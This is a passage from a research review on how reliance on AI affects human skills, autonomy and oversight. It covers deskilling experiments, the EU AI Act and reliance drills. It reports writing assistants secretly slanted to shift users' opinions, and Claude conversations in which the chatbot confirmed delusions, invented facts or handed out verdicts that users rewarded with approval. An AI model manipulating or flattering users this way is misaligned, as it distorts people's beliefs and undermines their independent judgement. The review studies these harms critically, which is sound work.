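The gap in the first experiment is unreliable. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying the chatbot's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left the control group with fewer weak performers. In the second experiment, they instead used a test taken before anyone had AI, and similar shares dropped out of both groups. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

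In all three experiments, the difference between the groups in problems skipped was about half the difference in problems solved, so giving up can explain at most about half of the AI group's shortfall. The rest came from wrong answers, some of which may also reflect low effort, since nobody earned more for getting problems right. The control group had also practised on every earlier problem unaided, so its advantage may partly reflect skill it gained rather than skill the AI group lost.

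In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. Because people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, the hints may not explain this difference. Those who had the chatbot available but ignored it did best, at 89%, which suggests that more capable or more motivated people chose to work alone. The groups had scored about the same on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems and may not have detected such differences.

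*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who requested AI help did worse once it was removed. But how much reasoning they still did themselves mattered more than how often they asked for help.

Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the final problems followed immediately, so we can learn little from the results about months of use. Surveys cover longer periods but cannot establish causes. In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Younger participants used AI more and scored lower, so age may explain part of the link.

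### Learning something for the first time

The evidence that AI can prevent people from learning a skill is stronger, because researchers can teach new material to randomly assigned groups. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Students with a plain chatbot did better during practice but scored 17% lower than the control group on a later exam without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this loss. This comparison is much better evidence for hints than Liu and colleagues' comparison, because the students did not choose their version.

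Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among programmers. They asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew, and then gave them a quiz. According to InfoQ (2026), those with an AI assistant averaged 50% and those without one averaged 67%, with the largest gap in questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment shows that people can use AI to produce working code while learning less about it, although these engineers did not lose any skill, since Trio was new to them.

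Some people do learn from AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose software suggested replies during chats. New and less skilled workers gained most. When the software failed unexpectedly, workers who had used it for some time still dealt with customers faster than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. These workers, unlike a student copying an answer, saw similar problems every day, decided whether to use each suggestion and watched how the customer responded.

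*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment with people of different education levels, also found no harm after the AI was removed, and modest gains among the less educated. But the final questions were about the same problem participants had just worked on with AI, so they may have remembered what it helped them find without getting better at solving new problems. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes another experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped participants while they used it, but researchers detected neither a loss nor any learning afterwards.

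### Which skills can safely lapse

People have given up many skills to machines without regretting it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter on the Polish study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor can focus more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

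This is a reasonable account of what could happen, but van de Sande and colleagues also claim that the Polish study shows it already happening. The study found a decline in one skill, which is not evidence that others improved. It did not measure how well doctors exposed the bowel lining or chose treatments, and it found no improvement in the detection of advanced adenomas.

The harm from a lost skill depends partly on how often people must work without the aid. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was about 8 points higher with AI. Suppose AI adds 8 points when it is on, but makes doctors 6 points worse when it is off. Patients as a group would then benefit if doctors used it in more than 43% of procedures. At 90%, the average gain would be 6.6 points. The result differs for the Polish centres, where detection was below its starting point even with AI.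 If AI caused the declines both with and without it, using it more often would have reduced the harm without producing a gain.

Students have more to lose, because one skill often supports the next. A calculator can handle fractions, but Liu and colleagues argue that people who never master them will struggle with algebra. An adult who forgets long division loses little by comparison. People can also value a skill for its own sake, even if a machine is better at it.

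### Hints and regular practice

Hints leave part of the work to the user, who therefore still gets practice. Bastani and colleagues' trial is good evidence that hints can prevent most of the harm to learning, at least in school mathematics. Hints work less well when a student can get the whole answer from another chatbot, which is why Liu and colleagues expect such measures to help only at the margins.

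For people who already have a skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off. Barkun and colleagues suggest that doctors early in their careers practise both with and without it. In the Polish study, however, doctors still performed 47% of the procedures without AI after it was introduced, and detection fell in those procedures. If AI caused the decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on what they missed, which they rarely get from an ordinary colonoscopy.

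When clinicians practise by working without AI on some days, the patients they examine on those days miss any benefit it brings. Simulation avoids this and can include rare cases with known answers. Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice teaches specific skills better than traditional clinical training, but they caution that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases seen in routine work.

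Aviation and nuclear power already require regular practice. Under US rules, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also take a test every year, which matters because hours on shift do not prove competence. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was ill-equipped to determine how often pilots did so. Hospitals could avoid that mistake by recording detection rates with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues propose.

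## How reliance affects independent judgement and human oversight

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research for policymakers by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, treats fading skills and automation bias as risks to human autonomy. It does so even though a doctor who finds fewer growths without AI has not obviously lost control over any decision.

### From competence to autonomy

Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that people's values and motives are their own, not the result of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation. On this account, cognitive offloading weakens competence because people get less practice in reasoning, and automation bias weakens it because people are less inclined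 to check the AI's output.

The review's main example of a lost skill is the Polish colonoscopy study, and it states that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI dropped by 6%. This wording understates the drop, because the detection rate fell by six percentage points, about a fifth of its starting level. It also overstates what the study established, since the doctors may have lost concentration rather than ability. The review came out before the Norwegian trial, which found no clear decline.

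Losing a skill does not necessarily reduce autonomy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but can still go wherever they want using GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values.

By that test, a doctor's ability to spot polyps unaided matters little to their autonomy while the AI works well. It matters more if the doctor suspects the AI is wrong but can no longer check. Critical thinking clearly matters by the same test, because people need it for almost any choice, but the evidence that AI erodes it is weaker. Bengio and colleagues rely on Gerlich's survey, which measured critical thinking by asking people to assess themselves.

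The same part of the review covers several risks largely unrelated to skill. Some AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional engagement, have tens of millions of users, and studies disagree about whether they relieve loneliness or deepen it. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues put at about 490,000 people. They find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness. They worry that false or flattering answers leave people worse informed, but note that AI can make medicine and science easier to understand.

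Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack an agreed definition of autonomy in this setting, access to records of how people use AI, and long-term studies. They call the idea that individual losses could add up to society-wide harm "highly speculative". Five months later, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) similarly described the path from individual to societal effects as poorly understood.

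### Writing assistants that change opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that AI can affect authenticity. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, while the others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

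Independent judges then rated the sentences. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to +1 (it is good), the average post moved about 0.29 towards the assistant's side. The shift was 0.38 among the fastest writers, so some people probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner, but it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

The writers' own opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

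Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, about standardised testing in schools, people who used a slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less, so new information cannot explain the whole effect.

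Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people with the assistant who accepted none of its words. This is more striking because the group probably included many who started out opposed to the assistant's position, since Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions.

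In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. People who wrote alone did not change their minds, while those who used the assistant shifted towards its position. Telling them about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of opinion shift as similar to automation bias. The comparison is loose, because whether social media is good for society has no answer a careful user could have checked. The experiments are better evidence about authenticity, since people adopted views without recognising where they came from. Any essay or conversation can change minds, and a changed opinion is not necessarily less authentic, but these cases are troubling because people mistook a one-sided source for a balanced one.

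The researchers slanted the assistants on purpose and measured opinions soon after the task, so the experiments do not show how much ordinary assistants influence people or how long the effect lasts. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites evidence that even seemingly neutral models have political and moral biases, and argues that any assistant must choose which examples and arguments to offer. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither study tested whether this precaution works.

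### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for such harms in everyday use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

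The researchers consider people disempowered if their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. The rates of severe potential for harm below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

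| Area | What counted as severe | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

(The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential, which is why it can exceed the severe rate.)

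About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind. Typically, users asked whether a partner was manipulative or what to text next, and Claude gave a verdict or a complete script. The rate was below 1% in conversations about software development.

These figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a person could have rated "mild" what the model rated "moderate". Signs of actual harm are probably undercounted, because someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

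Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had chosen to rate. Exchanges with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not theirs. This finding is partly circular, because the model often identified these cases from users' expressions of regret. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

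A company that trains its chatbot to win approval could therefore make these problems worse. The share of rated exchanges with potential for these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users or in the kind of person who leaves ratings.

### Is choosing to delegate a loss of autonomy?

Most people in these conversations asked for what they got. This supports the strongest objection to the concern about over-reliance, that choosing to delegate is itself an exercise of autonomy. People hire accountants, follow their doctors' advice and let friends pick the restaurant, and stopping them would restrict their freedom. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not disempowering in itself, yet they rate a case as severe when a user hands many decisions to Claude, whether or not the user is content, so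 some of their cases may involve people who are living as they wish.

A common view is that delegation remains autonomous only if people would endorse it on reflection and could reverse it. Someone who lets an app plan every route to save time for other things meets both conditions. A user who sends an AI-written message to a partner and then feels "it wasn't me" does not endorse the choice. Someone who wants to write their own letters again but no longer can is unable to reverse the delegation. Deskilling can therefore reduce autonomy even when someone chose every step freely. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because that choice would end all later ones.

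Whether people endorse their opinions on reflection is hard to test when AI may have influenced that reflection. In one experiment, people who learned afterwards that their AI writing assistant was biased kept their new opinions. They may have thought the matter over and agreed with the assistant, or been unable to undo its influence. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Reversibility is easier to measure. Researchers could take an assistant away for a few weeks, then see whether people can manage without it and whether they want it back. Sharma and colleagues could not do this, because they saw only single conversations.

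### Checking work one cannot do

A person's consent to losing a skill does less to justify the loss when other people depend on that skill. A radiologist may be happy to let an ability lapse, but patients may be counting on the radiologist to catch the software's mistakes.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, but only for someone who knows what a correct answer looks like. Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can still verify a finished one, because the rules are simple. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study, however, missed most errors that could be detected only with knowledge of the rules for reporting greenhouse gases.

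Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show how an organisation could lose its ability to check for errors. The organisation uses an automated checker and human reviewers, and it pays for the reviewers' practice and training only to the extent that the errors prevented justify the cost. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so extra human skill is worth less while the checker works. The organisation therefore cuts back on practice, and its reviewers are unprepared when the checker fails. The table shows the share of errors caught in their simulation.

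| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker is acting reasonably, because over a long run that includes failures it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. But the average is a poor guide if errors during a failure are especially harmful, or if an attacker can choose when to attack. Guaranteeing that staff could always catch at least half of the errors would raise the first organisation's costs by about 15%.

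Retraining that begins after a failure comes too late to help with the first decisions. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and retraining takes four periods to help. If the job requires a skill level of 1, they must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, to still meet that requirement at the fourth decision.

Nobody has measured these effects in a real organisation. The model also assumes that people and software can largely substitute for each other as sources of evidence. Some tools instead make expert judgement more valuable, which could give an organisation more reason to maintain it.

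Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers without the AI, using cases with known answers. The test must count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. A standard measure of the ability to tell good work from bad is

*d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct work rejected)*

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of correct work scores 1.645. One who catches 79% and rejects 20% gets almost exactly the same score. The second reviewer is more suspicious but no better at telling the difference.

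Academic conferences face a version of this problem when authors submit work they do not understand. The programme committee of STOC 2027, a leading theoretical computer science conference, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made submitting such work much easier. Authors may use AI, but one author of each submission must explain the work in a video. This tests understanding more directly than a ban on AI would, although authors could rehearse an explanation and viewers cannot ask follow-up questions. The conference has not yet taken place, so it is too early to judge the rule.

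### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the law does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

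Warnings about slanted writing assistants failed, which suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. The United Nations panel adds that nobody has turned human oversight into a requirement regulators can measure. An employer could appoint a qualified supervisor for an AI system without finding out whether that person catches its mistakes.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that this law came into force on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

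### AI literacy and reliance drills

The remedies Bengio and colleagues list include teaching AI literacy (the ability to use AI tools effectively) and running reliance drills. In a drill, an organisation deliberately puts errors into an AI system's output to see whether staff notice, much as companies send fake phishing emails to their own employees.

Researchers have tested parts of AI literacy teaching, with modest results. Skitka's lessons about automation bias reduced only one kind of error, and the doctors who had taken an AI course still did worse when researchers planted mistakes in the AI's advice. Literacy lessons also teach people about AI, but the participants who overlooked errors in greenhouse gas figures needed to know more about greenhouse gas reporting.

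There is less evidence that reliance drills work. Experiments have shown that planting errors can reveal over-reliance, but they have not shown that repeated drills at work reduce it. The closest test is a small experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in which 24 people managed a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely.

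Drills that plant errors in AI outputs could make staff reject good advice. An organisation that runs them should include correct outputs too, and record how often staff reject each kind.
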